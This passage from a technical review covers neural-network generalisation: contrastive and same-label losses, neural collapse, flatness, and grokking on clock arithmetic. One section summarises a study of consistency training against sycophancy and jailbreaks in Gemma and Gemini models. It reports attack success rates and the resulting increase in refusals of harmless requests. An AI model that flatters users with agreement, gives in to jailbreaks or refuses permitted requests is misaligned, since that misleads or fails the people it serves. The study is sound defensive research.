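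The contrastive loss beat ordinary cross-entropy in all four columns, but augmentation reduced its advantage on CIFAR-10 from 2.6 points to 0.6 and increased it on CIFAR-100 from 0.3 to 2.1. On CIFAR-10 without augmentation, fixing the output weights was enough to gain 1.7 of the 2.6 points, although that method does not compare images with each other. CIFAR-100 has a tenth as many images per class as CIFAR-10, so if scarce data alone explained the advantage, we would expect it to be larger on CIFAR-100 without augmentation, not smaller.

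Khosla and colleagues report gains of similar size with a larger network, ResNet-50. Accuracy rose from 95.0% to 96.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 75.3% to 76.5% on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet, the size of the gain depends on which cross-entropy result one compares it with:

| Network | Cross-entropy, published | Cross-entropy, their own run | Supervised contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 78.2% | 77.6% | 78.7% |
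| ResNet-200 | 80.6% | 80.9% | 81.4% |

"Supervised Contrastive Learning" emphasises that its ResNet-200 was 0.8 percentage points more accurate than the published result for that architecture. However, the published network was trained with different augmentation, and the gain was 0.5 points when both networks used the same augmentation. For ResNet-50, the gain was 1.1 points over the paper's own cross-entropy run, but only 0.1 over a published network trained with cross-entropy and CutMix, which pastes part of one image into another and mixes their labels. Combining CutMix with the contrastive loss might have raised accuracy further, but the paper left that for later work.

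They did rule out two simple explanations, more inputs per step and longer training. Cross-entropy reached only 77.5% with the same number of inputs per step as the contrastive loss (12,288), and extending its training to 1,400 epochs lowered accuracy to 77.0%. The contrastive loss was also less sensitive to the choice of optimiser, learning rate and augmentation. With the memory bank, ResNet-50 reached 79.1%, their best result for that network.

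However, we cannot credit the whole gain to pulling same-label images together, because the method also pushes classes apart, rescales the representations, and trains the classifier separately. Graf and colleagues' results show that the projection network is not essential, but don't separate the effects of these other changes.

### Mixing the classes instead

Frosst and colleagues did nearly the opposite and also improved accuracy. They used the soft nearest neighbour loss to mix the classes in the hidden layers. Averaged over four runs on each dataset, accuracy rose from 98.82% to 99.16% on MNIST and from 90.25% to 91.06% on Fashion-MNIST. On CIFAR-10, with a 15-layer ResNet, average accuracy over 100 runs rose from 89.71% to 89.90%.

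The MNIST result and Belharbi and colleagues' LeNet result both came from small convolutional networks trained on a large training set. Belharbi and colleagues cut the error from 1.23% to 1.04% by pulling same-label digits together in the last hidden layer. In the other experiment, mixing the classes throughout the hidden layers cut it from 1.18% to 0.84%. The set-ups differ in several ways, so this doesn't show that mixing is better, but it is hard to explain both gains by saying that same-label inputs should have similar representations.

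Frosst and colleagues also used an automatic search to set the weight of the extra term on CIFAR-10. The weight could make the term either separate the classes or mix them, and after 64 training runs the search had settled on a value that mixed them strongly.

This seems to contradict the case for a same-label constraint, but the search used one weight for all the hidden layers. It could separate the classes in every layer or mix them in every layer, but it could not separate them only in the last hidden layer, where Belharbi and colleagues found a benefit. Both groups found that separating the classes in the early layers is a bad idea. But Belharbi and colleagues proposed, as future work, a penalty that would push different classes apart in those layers, which Frosst and colleagues' results suggest would do harm.

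Measurements of ordinary training also suggest that the best arrangement depends on the layer. Frosst and colleagues tracked the layers in the last block of a ResNet as it trained on CIFAR-10. The classes separated in every layer at first, then mixed again in all but the final layer, where they kept separating until the end of training. They suggest that the lower layers learn to detect features that several classes share. Cars and trucks, for example, both have wheels. A network that groups images by such features can still separate the classes in a later layer.

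Belharbi and colleagues had seen something similar in a network that distinguished ones from sevens. During training, the average distance between digits of the same class stayed about the same in every hidden layer and fell only at the output. They considered this a flaw in ordinary training that a penalty could correct. If Frosst and colleagues are right, this pattern may instead be normal for useful early layers.

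*End-to-End Training Induces Information Bottleneck through Layer-Role Differentiation* (2024) gives some theoretical support for this account. It relates the soft nearest neighbour loss to a measure of statistical dependence between the labels and a layer's representations. Its theorem suggests that lowering this dependence helps to raise the loss, which means more mixing. The paper uses this to explain why compressing representations in the middle layers of an ordinarily trained network may be useful.

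Both findings can therefore hold if early layers should keep features that classes share and the last hidden layer should separate the classes. None of these experiments tested that combination by mixing classes in the early layers and constraining the last one in the same network. Both methods may also have helped because almost any extra constraint on the hidden layers might help a network that overfits freely. Frosst and colleagues deliberately left out dropout and other safeguards against overfitting, and Belharbi and colleagues' comparison network had none either. On photographs of house numbers, the network with mixed classes began to overfit about 5,000 steps later than the ordinary one, and overfitted less.

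### Less memorisation or better regularisation?

Regularisation is the general name for measures that reduce overfitting, such as weight decay, dropout and augmentation. None of these three compares same-label inputs, so a useful test of a same-label constraint is whether it does better than they do. Blot and colleagues made this comparison on CIFAR-10, tuning the strength of each method on validation data. These are the test accuracies:

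| Network | No regularisation | Weight decay | Dropout | *SHADE* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 64.68% | 66.52% | 66.70% | 70.45% |
| AlexNet | 83.25% | 83.54% | 85.95% | 85.96% |
| Inception | 91.21% | 92.87% | 91.34% | 93.56% |
| ResNet | 92.95% | 93.84% | 93.31% | 93.87% |

*SHADE* raised the ResNet's accuracy by 0.92 percentage points over no regularisation, but by only 0.03 points, or three test images, over tuned weight decay. On AlexNet, it classified one more test image correctly than dropout did. Its gain was larger on the fully connected network, at almost four points over the best alternative. The table compares the methods one at a time, so it does not show whether *SHADE* would improve a network that already uses weight decay.

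Here too, the gains were larger with less data. With 4,000 CIFAR-10 images, the Inception network was about 6 points more accurate with *SHADE* than without it. On digits with coloured and textured backgrounds, the gain was 10 to 15 points with fewer than 1,000 images. On ImageNet, a pretrained network's accuracy rose from 78.51% to 80.14% after fine-tuning (further training) with *SHADE*, but Blot and colleagues give no result for the same fine-tuning without it.

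Any of these gains would probably count as less memorisation under Feldman's definition, because the average memorisation score matches the generalisation gap. If two networks both fit all their training labels, the one with the lower test error has the lower score. If all of Graf and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks fitted their training images perfectly, the average score without augmentation was about 0.164 with cross-entropy and 0.138 with the contrastive loss. But augmentation alone would then have lowered the cross-entropy score to 0.063. A lower score means that the network depends less on individual examples, but it isn't evidence that the constraint made the network find a rule that same-label inputs share.

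Even the larger gains on small datasets do not require a constraint on hidden representations. Zhan, Zhou and Shen (2026), in *Generative Cross-Entropy*, changed only how the loss scores the network's outputs. Their loss takes the probability that the network gives to an image's correct class, as cross-entropy does, but divides it by the total probability given to that class over the whole mini-batch:

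loss for i = −log [ p(correct class of i, given image i) / Σ over all j of p(correct class of i, given image j) ]

The loss gives a network little credit for recognising a cat if it calls everything a cat. As with a contrastive loss, each image's score depends on the other images in the mini-batch, but the loss doesn't compare their hidden representations. With 2,000 CIFAR-10 training images and a ResNet-50, accuracy rose from 72.51% to 76.61%, averaged over five runs. With 5,000 images, the gain was only 1.15 points. The gains from same-label penalties also shrank with more data.

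Zhan and colleagues also tried the supervised contrastive loss with 2,000 images, and it did noticeably worse than cross-entropy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a 100-class subset of ImageNet. This is the opposite of what we would expect from the digit experiments. These networks had weight decay and strong augmentation, including CutMix, so there may have been less overfitting left for a constraint to prevent.

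The comparison may also have put the contrastive loss at a disadvantage. The standard setting was 200 epochs with mini-batches of 100, which is only 4,000 steps, compared with 100,000 in Graf and colleagues' experiments. With 100 classes, a mini-batch of that size contains few same-label pairs. CutMix also gives an image a mixture of two labels, which the standard contrastive loss cannot use. The result is a good reason to doubt that the contrastive loss always helps when data are scarce, but a fair test would need to tune the training settings for that loss separately.

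*Utilization of Neighbor Information for Image Classification with Different Levels of Supervision* (2025) likewise found a supervised contrastive term redundant. Its tasks include clustering images, so the result is weaker evidence about ordinary classification.

### Matching outputs or activations in language models

Language models allow a more direct comparison between training for consistent answers and training for consistent hidden representations. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) studies two situations in which irrelevant text changes a model's answer. In sycophancy, the model agrees with a user's wrong opinion. In a jailbreak, a misleading prompt gets the model to fulfil a harmful request it would normally refuse.

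Each training pair consists of a clean prompt and a wrapped prompt, which adds the opinion or the jailbreak text. The two deserve the same answer, but they are versions of one request. This makes the task easier than matching two different cats, and closer to data augmentation. The researchers compared two ways of training on these pairs:

- Output consistency: record the model's own answer to the clean prompt, then use cross-entropy to train it to give that answer to the wrapped prompt.
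- Activation consistency: record the original model's hidden representations of the clean prompt, then train the model to bring its representations of the wrapped prompt closer to them in squared distance. The penalty covers every layer, but only the stretch of text at the end that both prompts share. It does not use the answers.

Before any training, an experiment tested whether matching representations could reduce sycophancy. When representations from the clean prompt were copied into Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, as it processed the wrapped prompt, the model avoided sycophancy 86% of the time, compared with 49% normally. When they were copied into only one layer, it avoided it 65% of the time.

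For training, they used questions from three other datasets and then tested the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. In each cell below, the first number is how often the model avoided sycophancy, and the second is its accuracy on the unaltered questions:

| Model | Before training | Output consistency | Activation consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% / 61.0% | 61.7% / 61.6% | 64.0% / 58.6% |
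| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% / 76.9% | 80.0% / 78.7% | 82.4% / 77.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% / 65.9% | 74.0% / 66.0% | 73.3% / 66.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% / 81.4% | 79.5% / 82.3% | 80.1% / 83.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% / 90.3% | 89.2% / 89.1% | 86.7% / 87.8% |

Both methods reduced sycophancy on new questions by about the same amount, except in Gemini 2.5 Flash, where activation consistency made little difference. Neither reliably improved accuracy on the unaltered questions. Activation consistency raised it in three models and lowered it in two.

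Output consistency worked much better than activation consistency against jailbreaks. In one test of Gemini 2.5 Flash, it reduced the share of successful attacks from 67.8% to 2.9%, while activation consistency reduced it only to 52.2%. But output consistency also made the model more likely to refuse harmless requests that look harmful. On one set of these, the share the model answered fell from 98.1% to 73.1% with output consistency and to 95.2% with activation consistency. Combining the two methods gave about the same results as output consistency alone.

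Irpan and colleagues expected activation consistency to be either too hard to train or much more effective, because it constrains the computation more directly. It may be weak partly because its penalty covers only the shared ending of the prompts, and some jailbreaks add text at the end, which leaves little shared ending to cover. Applying the penalty at every position made training unstable.

Early layers mattered here, unlike in the digit experiments. When the researchers trained only the later half of Gemma 2 2B's layers, the model avoided sycophancy 60.0% of the time, compared with 64.0% when they trained all of them. Training only the later half did give slightly higher MMLU accuracy. Early layers probably helped here because each wrapped prompt has its own target. An early layer can learn to represent a wrapped prompt like the clean version of the same question while still distinguishing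 that question from others, whereas Belharbi and colleagues' penalty pushes an early layer to represent all threes alike.

The two methods also changed Gemma 3 4B in different ways. Training for consistent outputs moved the representations of the clean and wrapped prompts further apart, while training for consistent activations hardly lowered the cross-entropy on the target answers. A model can therefore learn to answer two prompts alike, including on questions it has not seen, while its hidden representations of them become less similar.

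## Does tighter clustering cause generalisation?

Tight clusters on new data limit a network's error, but there is little evidence that tightening the clusters of the training data makes a network generalise. Two papers from 2025 seem to disagree. Sakamoto and Sato argue that grokking happens when the representations of each class contract. In *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not*, Han, Adilova and colleagues trained networks to resist that contraction and found that this did not reduce their accuracy.

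### A bound on the test error

Sakamoto and Sato fix the scale by dividing every representation by the length of the longest one the encoder can produce. Their Theorem 3.2 bounds the true risk using the within-class variance over the whole population.

With two classes, the last layer draws a flat boundary between them. Let m be the distance from a class's mean representation to the boundary, and v the population within-class variance of that class. If the mean is on the correct side of the boundary, then

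chance of misclassifying an input of that class ≤ v / (v + m²)

The proof has two steps:

1. To be misclassified, an input's representation must lie at least m from its class mean, measured towards the boundary. By Cantelli's inequality, a standard result, a random quantity with variance s² falls at least m below its mean with probability at most s²/(s² + m²).
2. Here s² is the variance in one direction only, so it cannot exceed the total variance v. Replacing s² with v gives the bound.

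Suppose two classes are equally common and both means lie 0.3 from the boundary. With a variance of 0.09, the bound is 0.09/(0.09 + 0.09), or 0.5, which is no better than guessing. With a variance of 0.01, it is 0.01/(0.01 + 0.09), or 0.1.

The real error can be far lower than the bound. If the representations followed a bell curve and varied only towards and away from the boundary, the errors in these two cases would be about 16% and 0.1%. If the variance of 0.09 were instead spread evenly over 200 directions, the variance towards the boundary would be only 0.00045, and Cantelli's inequality would limit the error to 0.5%. The theorem adds one term for each wrong class. With ten classes, nine are wrong, so terms of 0.1 each give a bound of 0.9, which is again no better than guessing.

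The theorem also gives only a sufficient condition for generalising. A small variance guarantees a small error if the class means are well placed, but a network with a large variance could still generalise, because much of that variance may lie in directions that the last layer ignores.

### The gap between training and population variance

A same-label constraint can only lower the variance of the training representations, whereas the bound depends on the variance over the population. Sakamoto and Sato's Theorem 4.1 limits the difference between the two. With high probability, it is at most of the order of

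(log n / √n) · (S · B_x / B_g) · R · √(log d)

plus smaller terms. The symbols are:

- n is the number of training examples in the class.
- S is the product, over the encoder's layers, of the most that each layer's weights can stretch an input.
- B_x is the length of the longest input, and B_g that of the longest representation. S · B_x is thus the longest representation that the weights might allow, and dividing by B_g compares it with the longest one that occurs.
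- R is another measure of the size of the weight matrices, and d is the width of the widest layer.

More examples therefore narrow the gap, and large weights can widen it. For example, the lookup encoder described earlier stores the class of every training input, so its training variance is zero. But it has to jump between class points whenever neighbouring inputs have different labels. If the inputs were a hundred times closer together, its output weights would have to be a hundred times larger.

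Whether a variance penalty helps depends on how the network reduces the variance. Suppose the training and population variances are both 0.09, and the penalty brings the training variance to zero. If the network finds features that all inputs of the class share, the population variance also falls, which lowers the bound on the error. If it memorises the training inputs instead, the gap between the two variances can grow to 0.09, leaving the bound at 0.5.

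The theorem is more useful as a guide to what widens or narrows the gap than as an estimate of its size in practice. For a network and training set of the size that Sakamoto and Sato use in their main experiments, the constants in the proof give a limit of more than 600, although the rescaled variance cannot exceed 1.

### Clusters of training images and of test images

Hui and colleagues measured how tightly training and test images clustered by class, using the ratio of within-class to between-class variance. They trained a ResNet-18 on between 12,500 and 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, and a VGG11 (an 11-layer image network) on subsets of Fashion-MNIST. As the training set grew, the test images of each class clustered more tightly, but the training images clustered less tightly.

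Part of this pattern may come from when training stopped. Hui and colleagues stopped each run once the loss reached a fixed low value. They expect that with unlimited training, the training variance would reach zero for every training-set size. They also warn against reading much into test variance and test error falling together. A network whose representations of new cats are widely scattered will make noisy decisions about them, so lower test variance is almost part of lower test error and does little to explain it.

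They distinguish two kinds of collapse on new data. In weak collapse, every new input lands on one of the class points, though possibly the wrong one. In strong collapse, each input lands on the point for its most probable class. Strong collapse would guarantee good accuracy, but it is unrealistic. Their definition requires it at every training-set size, so even a network trained on ten examples would have to classify as well as any classifier could.

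A network also doesn't need collapsed training representations to generalise. Hui and colleagues point to networks trained for less than one pass through a very large dataset. These networks never fit their training set, so its representations do not collapse, but they can be as accurate as networks that fit theirs perfectly.

Tight clusters can also make a network less useful for other tasks. In another experiment, Hui and colleagues trained a network to tell odd digits from even ones, then fine-tuned it to recognise all ten digits. Checkpoints with tighter training clusters had lower accuracy after fine-tuning. The same happened with CIFAR-10 when the original task was to tell animals from vehicles. In the extreme case, if all odd digits shared one point and all even digits another, no classifier using only those representations could score more than 20% on the ten digits.

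### Grokking as delayed contraction

Training and population variance may still fall together within a single training run, and Sakamoto and Sato propose that this happens in grokking. They trained a fully connected network with three hidden layers of 200 units on 1,000 MNIST digits for 300,000 steps. To produce grokking, they made the starting weights eight times larger than usual, as earlier work had done.

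Early on, the network separated the training images, but its representations of unseen images were widely scattered. A class's average unseen image was moving to the correct side of the boundary, but many unseen images were still on the wrong side. By step 100,000, the representations of each class's training images had shrunk almost to a point, and those of the unseen images had moved closer together too. Training accuracy was 100% and test accuracy was 88%. We would expect this from the bound if m is already positive and v falls.

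Sakamoto and Sato then repeated the training with different amounts of weight decay, using five random starts for each. At every setting, the network fitted the training set well before the training variance fell and test accuracy rose, which happened together. Stronger weight decay made both changes happen earlier. They found the same pattern on Fashion-MNIST.

Their Theorem 4.3 offers an explanation for the delay. For gradient descent with learning rate η and weight decay λ, and ignoring logarithmic factors, it gives two time scales:

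- about 1/η steps to fit the training set
- about 1/(λη) steps for the training variance to become small

With the learning rate of 0.001 and weight decay of 0.01 from the run above, these timescales are 1,000 and 100,000 steps. The second process is slower because it depends on weight decay, which gradually brings the weights of the last layer into balance with those of the layer before it. Once the weights are balanced, a close fit at the output implies tight clusters in the hidden representation.

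Rupa (2026), in *Neural Collapse Dynamics*, also found that a network can fit its training data and still not have collapsed hundreds of epochs later. One network trained with cross-entropy alone reached 100% training accuracy by epoch 10, but its variance ratio was still above 0.076 after 600 epochs. Rupa usually counts a network as collapsed only when this ratio falls below 0.01. The amount of weight decay affected when collapse happened, and too much or too little prevented it.

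The experiments don't fully match the theorem. The theorem assumes a squared-error loss, a smooth activation function and a first layer with at least as many units as there are training examples, but the MNIST network used ReLU, which isn't smooth, and had 200 units for 1,000 images. The theorem shows that the variance is small after about 1/(λη) steps, but it doesn't rule out an earlier fall. The experiments also used AdamW, which applies weight decay separately from the gradient of the loss. Rupa cites a proof by other researchers that this form of weight decay prevents full convergence to neural collapse, though the variance can evidently still fall a long way.

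Results from other networks are mixed. A convolutional network's test accuracy on MNIST rose together with its training accuracy, so it did not grok. Its clusters were already tight when it first fitted the training images, so the account still holds. A small transformer fits the account less well, because its test accuracy tracked the ratio of within-class to between-class variance rather than the rescaled within-class variance. Sakamoto and Sato explain that its class means had not yet separated, so tight clusters were not enough. They leave out clock arithmetic because they consider it closer to predicting a number than to choosing a category.

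### Why weight decay doesn't settle the question

In these experiments, Sakamoto and Sato changed the weight decay and measured the variance, rather than penalising the variance directly. Weight decay also shrinks all the weights, and by Theorem 4.1 smaller weights can narrow the gap between training and population variance. Weight decay could therefore improve generalisation even if the tighter training clusters were only a side effect.

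Other explanations of grokking also give weight decay the main role, including Varma and colleagues' account based on smaller weights. *A Theoretical Analysis of Generalization Dynamics in Neural Networks under Gradient Descent* (2026) divides the inputs into small cells and measures how much the network's output varies within each. Grokking occurs when this variation takes longer to shrink than the training loss. All three accounts predict that some quantity will improve late, at about the same time as test accuracy, so observing such an improvement is not enough to identify the cause. Testing whether clustering is the cause requires changing the clusters while keeping everything else fixed.

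### Preventing collapse

Han and colleagues tried to do this by reversing a same-label constraint. They measure collapse with a quantity called neural collapse clustering (NCC):

NCC = Σ over pairs of classes (V₁ + V₂) / (2 · ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖²)

Here V is the sum of squared distances from a class's training representations to their mean, and μ is that mean. A low value indicates tight, well-separated clusters. They then trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 to minimise

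cross-entropy − λ · NCC

Because of the minus sign, training rewards the network for loosening its clusters or moving them closer together. With λ = 0.001, NCC dipped briefly and then rose for the rest of the 250 epochs, and the angles between the class means moved far from those of a simplex. Averaged over three runs, validation accuracy (accuracy on held-out images) was about 78%, the same as with ordinary training.

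This is good evidence that a network can generalise as well as usual without its training representations collapsing. It has some important limits, though:

- Only one penalty strength worked. With λ = 0.01 training broke down, and with 0.0001 or less the penalty had almost no effect.
- The networks were not very accurate. With data augmentation and a version of ResNet-18 better suited to small images, validation accuracy reached 94%, but the penalty no longer raised NCC. The experiment therefore does not show that a network can reach 94% without collapse.
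- CIFAR-10 does not show delayed generalisation in this set-up. Han and colleagues did not suppress collapse in a network that groks.

The paper's abstract also states that models "encouraged to collapse" generalised equally well. But the experiments only compare networks kept from collapsing with ordinary networks, which tend to collapse on their own. No experiment adds a loss term that tightens the clusters more than ordinary training does, as a same-label constraint would.

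Torkamani, Gouk and Sarkar (2026), in *Generalization in Neural Networks Through the Lens of Magnitude Potential*, used the same penalty at the same strength. They studied a ratio comparing how well the training examples of an input's own class cover that input with how well the whole training set covers it. On CIFAR-100, inputs with a lower ratio tended to have higher Feldman-style memorisation scores, with a rank correlation of −0.76 at the best setting. On CIFAR-10, the ratio changed in nearly the same way during training whether or not the penalty suppressed collapse.

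They calculate the ratio from the class scores, but the penalty acts on the hidden representation. The penalty may therefore have spread the clusters mostly in directions that do not affect the scores, which would explain why neither accuracy nor the ratio changed. The experiment would then provide less evidence about variance towards the boundaries between classes, which is the variance that causes errors.

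### Flatness as the rival explanation

Han and colleagues argue that flatness matters more than collapse. A network is at a flat solution if small changes to its weights barely affect the training loss, and at a sharp one if they raise it a lot. Simple measures of flatness have the same problem with scale as within-class variance. If we multiply every hidden representation by ten and divide the last layer's weights by ten, the predictions stay the same, but a change of a given size to those weights now affects the predictions more.

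Relative flatness, introduced by Petzka and colleagues in 2021, corrects for this by taking the size of the weights into account. Opazo (2026), in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, gives its exact value for the last layer under cross-entropy. For one example, it is equivalent to

relative flatness = ‖h‖² · Σ p_k · ‖w_k − w̄‖²

Here h is the hidden representation, p_k the predicted probability of class k, w_k the last layer's weights for that class, and w̄ the average of the w_k weighted by those probabilities. Despite the name, a low value means the solution is flat. The value is low when the network is nearly certain of one class, because w̄ is then almost equal to that class's weights and the other classes contribute little.

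In a small transformer learning clock arithmetic, Han and colleagues found that relative flatness stayed high during memorisation and dropped sharply when the network began to generalise. NCC also dropped sharply then, but it had started to fall during memorisation. They concluded that flatness is the better sign of generalisation.

To test whether flatness is necessary, they trained networks with an extra term that rewards sharp solutions. All the networks still reached nearly 100% training accuracy, but validation accuracy fell:

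| Network and data | Ordinary training | With the reward for sharpness |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 78% | 60% |
| Vision transformer, 100 ImageNet classes | 42–43% | 38% |
| TinyBERT, SST-5 (sentiment of sentences, five classes) | 44% | 38% |
| DistilGPT2, SST-5 | 45% | 37% |

When they removed the extra term partway through training, validation accuracy rose to about the ordinary level, which resembles grokking. On CIFAR-10, the measured value fell from 2,210 just before the removal to 1.9 at the end. However, they also raised the learning rate, changed its schedule and turned on weight decay at the same time to help the network leave the sharp solution, so we can't tell how much of the recovery came from removing the term alone.

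Their additional runs are also evidence against the claim that flatness is necessary for generalisation. With a weaker reward for sharpness, the CIFAR-10 network was still sharp but only slightly less accurate than the ordinary one. With a tighter limit on the size of the last layer's weights, it was also sharp and reached about 75% accuracy. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) likewise found both sharp and flat models that generalised perfectly on artificial tasks.

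### What the sharpness experiments changed

The extra term in these experiments is not relative flatness itself. Han and colleagues used a simpler formula that can only overestimate it:

‖W‖² · ‖h‖² · (1 − Σ p_k²)

where ‖W‖² is the sum of all the squared weights in the last layer. Opazo points out that this formula can give different values for networks that make identical predictions. Take a two-class network with one hidden number and last-layer weights of 5 and −5. Adding 5 to both gives 10 and 0, which raises both class scores equally and leaves the probabilities unchanged. The exact relative flatness is also unchanged, but ‖W‖² doubles from 50 to 100, and so does the formula.

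The two versions of the network would then receive different training updates, even though they are the same classifier. Opazo confirmed this in 45 paired tests on arithmetic and image models. In longer runs on CIFAR-10, the extra term greatly reduced generalisation, and the effect was reversible. The evidence that the term specifically delays generalisation after memorisation was less consistent. The term clearly harms generalisation, but we cannot be sure that it does so by making the solution sharp.

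Flatness on the training set does not guarantee generalisation either. The four-input lookup encoder from earlier, with class points at +1 and −1 and last-layer weights of 5 and −5, has an exact relative flatness of 0.0045 on every training input, where lower means flatter. Doubling the weights lowers this to 0.0000008, so a network that has stored arbitrary labels can be as flat as we like. In the simpler setting of convex problems, *Flat Minima and Generalization* (2025) constructs cases where flat solutions generalise badly and sharp ones generalise perfectly.

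Han and colleagues proved that neural collapse leads to flatness, as the same example illustrates. Once the clusters have collapsed, cross-entropy can keep falling only if the last layer's weights grow, and as they grow, the relative flatness tends to zero. This helps explain why collapse and flatness so often appear together.

Han and colleagues accept that flatness isn't enough for generalisation. Their claim also requires the training representations to be representative of new data, which the lookup encoder's are not. In their arithmetic experiments, an estimate of this representativeness improved when validation accuracy first began to rise. But the condition comes close to assuming what we want to explain, since a network whose training representations resemble those of new inputs already has most of what it needs to generalise. Han and colleagues also note that training for flatter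 solutions does not substantially improve accuracy.

### Do the two papers conflict?

Sakamoto and Sato discuss the other paper in an appendix and see no contradiction. NCC falls when the class means move apart, even if no cluster gets tighter. For example, doubling the distances between the means cuts it to a quarter. Fitting the training set moves the means apart, so NCC would fall during memorisation even if the contraction that matters for generalisation came later.

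This explanation of the difference in timing is reasonable, but nobody has tested it by measuring within-class variance separately in the arithmetic networks. It also fits poorly with Sakamoto and Sato's own transformer result, where within-class variance tracked accuracy less closely than a measure that includes the separation of the means. The network in which NCC fell early was also a transformer.

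Their reply does not address the experiment in which Han and colleagues suppressed collapse. That result is compatible with Theorem 3.2, which makes low population variance sufficient for low error but not necessary. The population variance of those networks may also have changed little in the directions that matter, since NCC covers only training images. But the result conflicts with the stronger claim in the same appendix that the fall in variance is "actually responsible" for generalisation in grokking, if we read that as a claim about networks in general. A network does not need collapsed training clusters to generalise, at least on CIFAR-10 at moderate accuracy.

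The mathematics of the two papers is therefore consistent, but they disagree about what causes what. Neither directly tests whether tightening the clusters helps, which is the more useful question for a same-label constraint. A direct test would add a penalty on within-class variance to the training loss of a network that groks, keeping weight decay fixed. If contraction causes generalisation, the network should generalise sooner. If contraction only accompanies generalisation, the penalty should tighten the training clusters without changing the delay before the network generalises. Howe's experiments with a supervised contrastive loss on the 97-hour clock come closest to this test.

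## Does it matter which inputs are treated as alike?

It matters a great deal in the one setting where researchers have tested it directly. Howe added the same contrastive term to a network learning addition on the 97-hour clock, and varied which inputs the term treated as alike. Almost every run generalised with some groupings, and almost none did with others. But the network also generalised in every run without the term, so a good grouping mainly affected how long generalisation took.

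### One contrastive term, five groupings

Howe ran the experiments in two studies, both from July 2026. The network is a one-layer version of the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Howe trained it with weight decay on 30% of the possible pairs. Each step uses all of these training pairs, so one step is one epoch.

In most runs the loss also included the supervised contrastive term. This term normally groups inputs by label, but Howe also tried other groupings. The cross-entropy term always used the correct answers. A run counted as generalising if its test accuracy was at least 95% at three checks in a row within 50,000 epochs.

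| Inputs that the term treats as alike | A partner for the input (50, 60) | Runs that generalised |
|---|---|---|
| No contrastive term | none | 10 of 10 |
| Same sum, a + b (the true labels) | (6, 7) | 22 of 30 |
| Same difference, a − b | (60, 70) | 14 of 15 |
| Swapped pairs, (a, b) and (b, a) | (60, 50) | 15 of 15 |
| Same range of sizes ("magnitude bands") | a pair of similar size | 1 of 15 |
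| Random groups | an arbitrary pair | 0 of 20 |

If the grouping made no difference, a gap as large as the one between the true labels and the random groups would occur by chance about once in eight million trials. The smaller gaps are much weaker evidence. Ootani (2026) reports in *Small Enough to Know Everything* that changing how the computer rounds numbers reversed the outcome of 16–19% of runs in similar small networks, although the overall share that generalised stayed about the same. So 14 of 15 is not good evidence that grouping by difference works better than the true labels.

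### The comparison with ordinary training

The most important result for a same-label constraint is that all 10 networks trained with cross-entropy and weight decay alone generalised. Constraining with the true labels could not improve on that, and eight of the 30 runs that did so failed to generalise in time.

Howe did ten runs at each of three weights for the contrastive term. Eight runs generalised at a weight of 0.1, six at 0.3 and eight at 1. There were only ten ordinary runs to compare against, and a gap this large would arise by chance about 17% of the time, so the term may not have made training less reliable.

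The true labels did reduce the number of epochs some runs needed, by a factor of at most 2.75. With a weight of 1, the median factor was only 1.25. Each epoch took about 1.5 times as long with the term, so a run with the median reduction needed about 20% more computing time than ordinary training.

Some of the runs that missed the deadline were still improving, and one had reached a test accuracy of 28%. Ootani recommends treating such runs as unfinished observations instead of failures. None of the 20 networks trained with random groups generalised by the deadline, but this does not prove that they never would.

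The first study used weight decay throughout, and networks trained in the ordinary way always generalised with it. The study therefore does not show whether using the true labels could make a network generalise if it would otherwise never do so.

### Why shared features matter more than shared labels

To see why the groupings had such different effects, we need to know how these networks add. Google PAIR, a research group at Google, trained a small network on a 67-hour clock and saw regular waves appear in its weights as test accuracy rose. A wave assigns each number an angle. On the 97-hour clock, a wave with k cycles puts the number a at 360° × k × a/97. The network can then add in three steps:

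1. Turn a and b into angles θ_a and θ_b, and represent each by its cosine and sine.
2. Combine these into the cosine of the summed angle, using cos(θ_a + θ_b) = cos θ_a · cos θ_b − sin θ_a · sin θ_b, and do the same for its sine.
3. Give the highest score to the answer whose own angle matches the sum.

For example, with k = 1 the numbers 50 and 60 have angles of 185.57° and 222.68°. These add up to 408.25°, and subtracting a full turn leaves 48.25°, which is the angle of 13. Neighbouring answers would score almost as high with this wave alone, so the network combines several waves with different values of k.

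Subtraction needs the same cosines and sines as addition, because cos(θ_a − θ_b) = cos θ_a · cos θ_b + sin θ_a · sin θ_b, which differs from the addition formula only in the sign of the sine term. Grouping inputs by a − b therefore rewards the network for building features that addition also needs. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) provides some independent support. It froze encoders trained on addition and trained a linear classifier on each to predict a − b. The classifier was more accurate on unseen pairs when the encoder had generalised on addition than when it had not.

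Grouping inputs by their difference works surprisingly well, given that it never pulls together two inputs with the same label. The sum and the difference together determine a and b (97 is odd), so two different inputs with the same sum cannot also have the same difference. For example, the term pulls (50, 60), whose label is 13, towards (60, 70), whose label is 33, and pushes it away from (6, 7), whose label is also 13. In a random grouping, about 1% of the pairs do share a label. Yet 14 of 15 runs generalised when inputs were grouped by difference, and none of 20 did with random grouping.

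So these networks do not need the contrastive term to bring same-label inputs together. They can satisfy the term and still add correctly because it acts only on a projection of the representation, which leaves at least 64 directions free to represent the sum.

To group numbers into magnitude bands, the network has to build different features, which do not help it add. The size of a number has little meaning on a clock, where 96 and 0 are neighbours. A wave with k = 30 puts 1 and 2 about 111° apart, so it is of little use for grouping numbers by size. After the first study, Howe predicted that a grouping of this kind would behave like the random one, and the second study confirmed it. This makes the explanation more convincing than if Howe had devised it after seeing the result.

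When the groups are random, no feature of an input predicts its group. The network has to memorise which of 97 groups each of about 2,820 inputs belongs to, so satisfying the contrastive term amounts to fitting random labels. A badly chosen constraint can therefore cause memorisation rather than prevent it.

These results give mixed evidence on whether tighter clusters cause generalisation. With the true labels, unseen inputs began to cluster by answer thousands of epochs before test accuracy jumped, and some runs generalised early. This is what we would expect if contraction helps. But the network still generalised when inputs were grouped by difference, which works against clustering by answer in the projected space.

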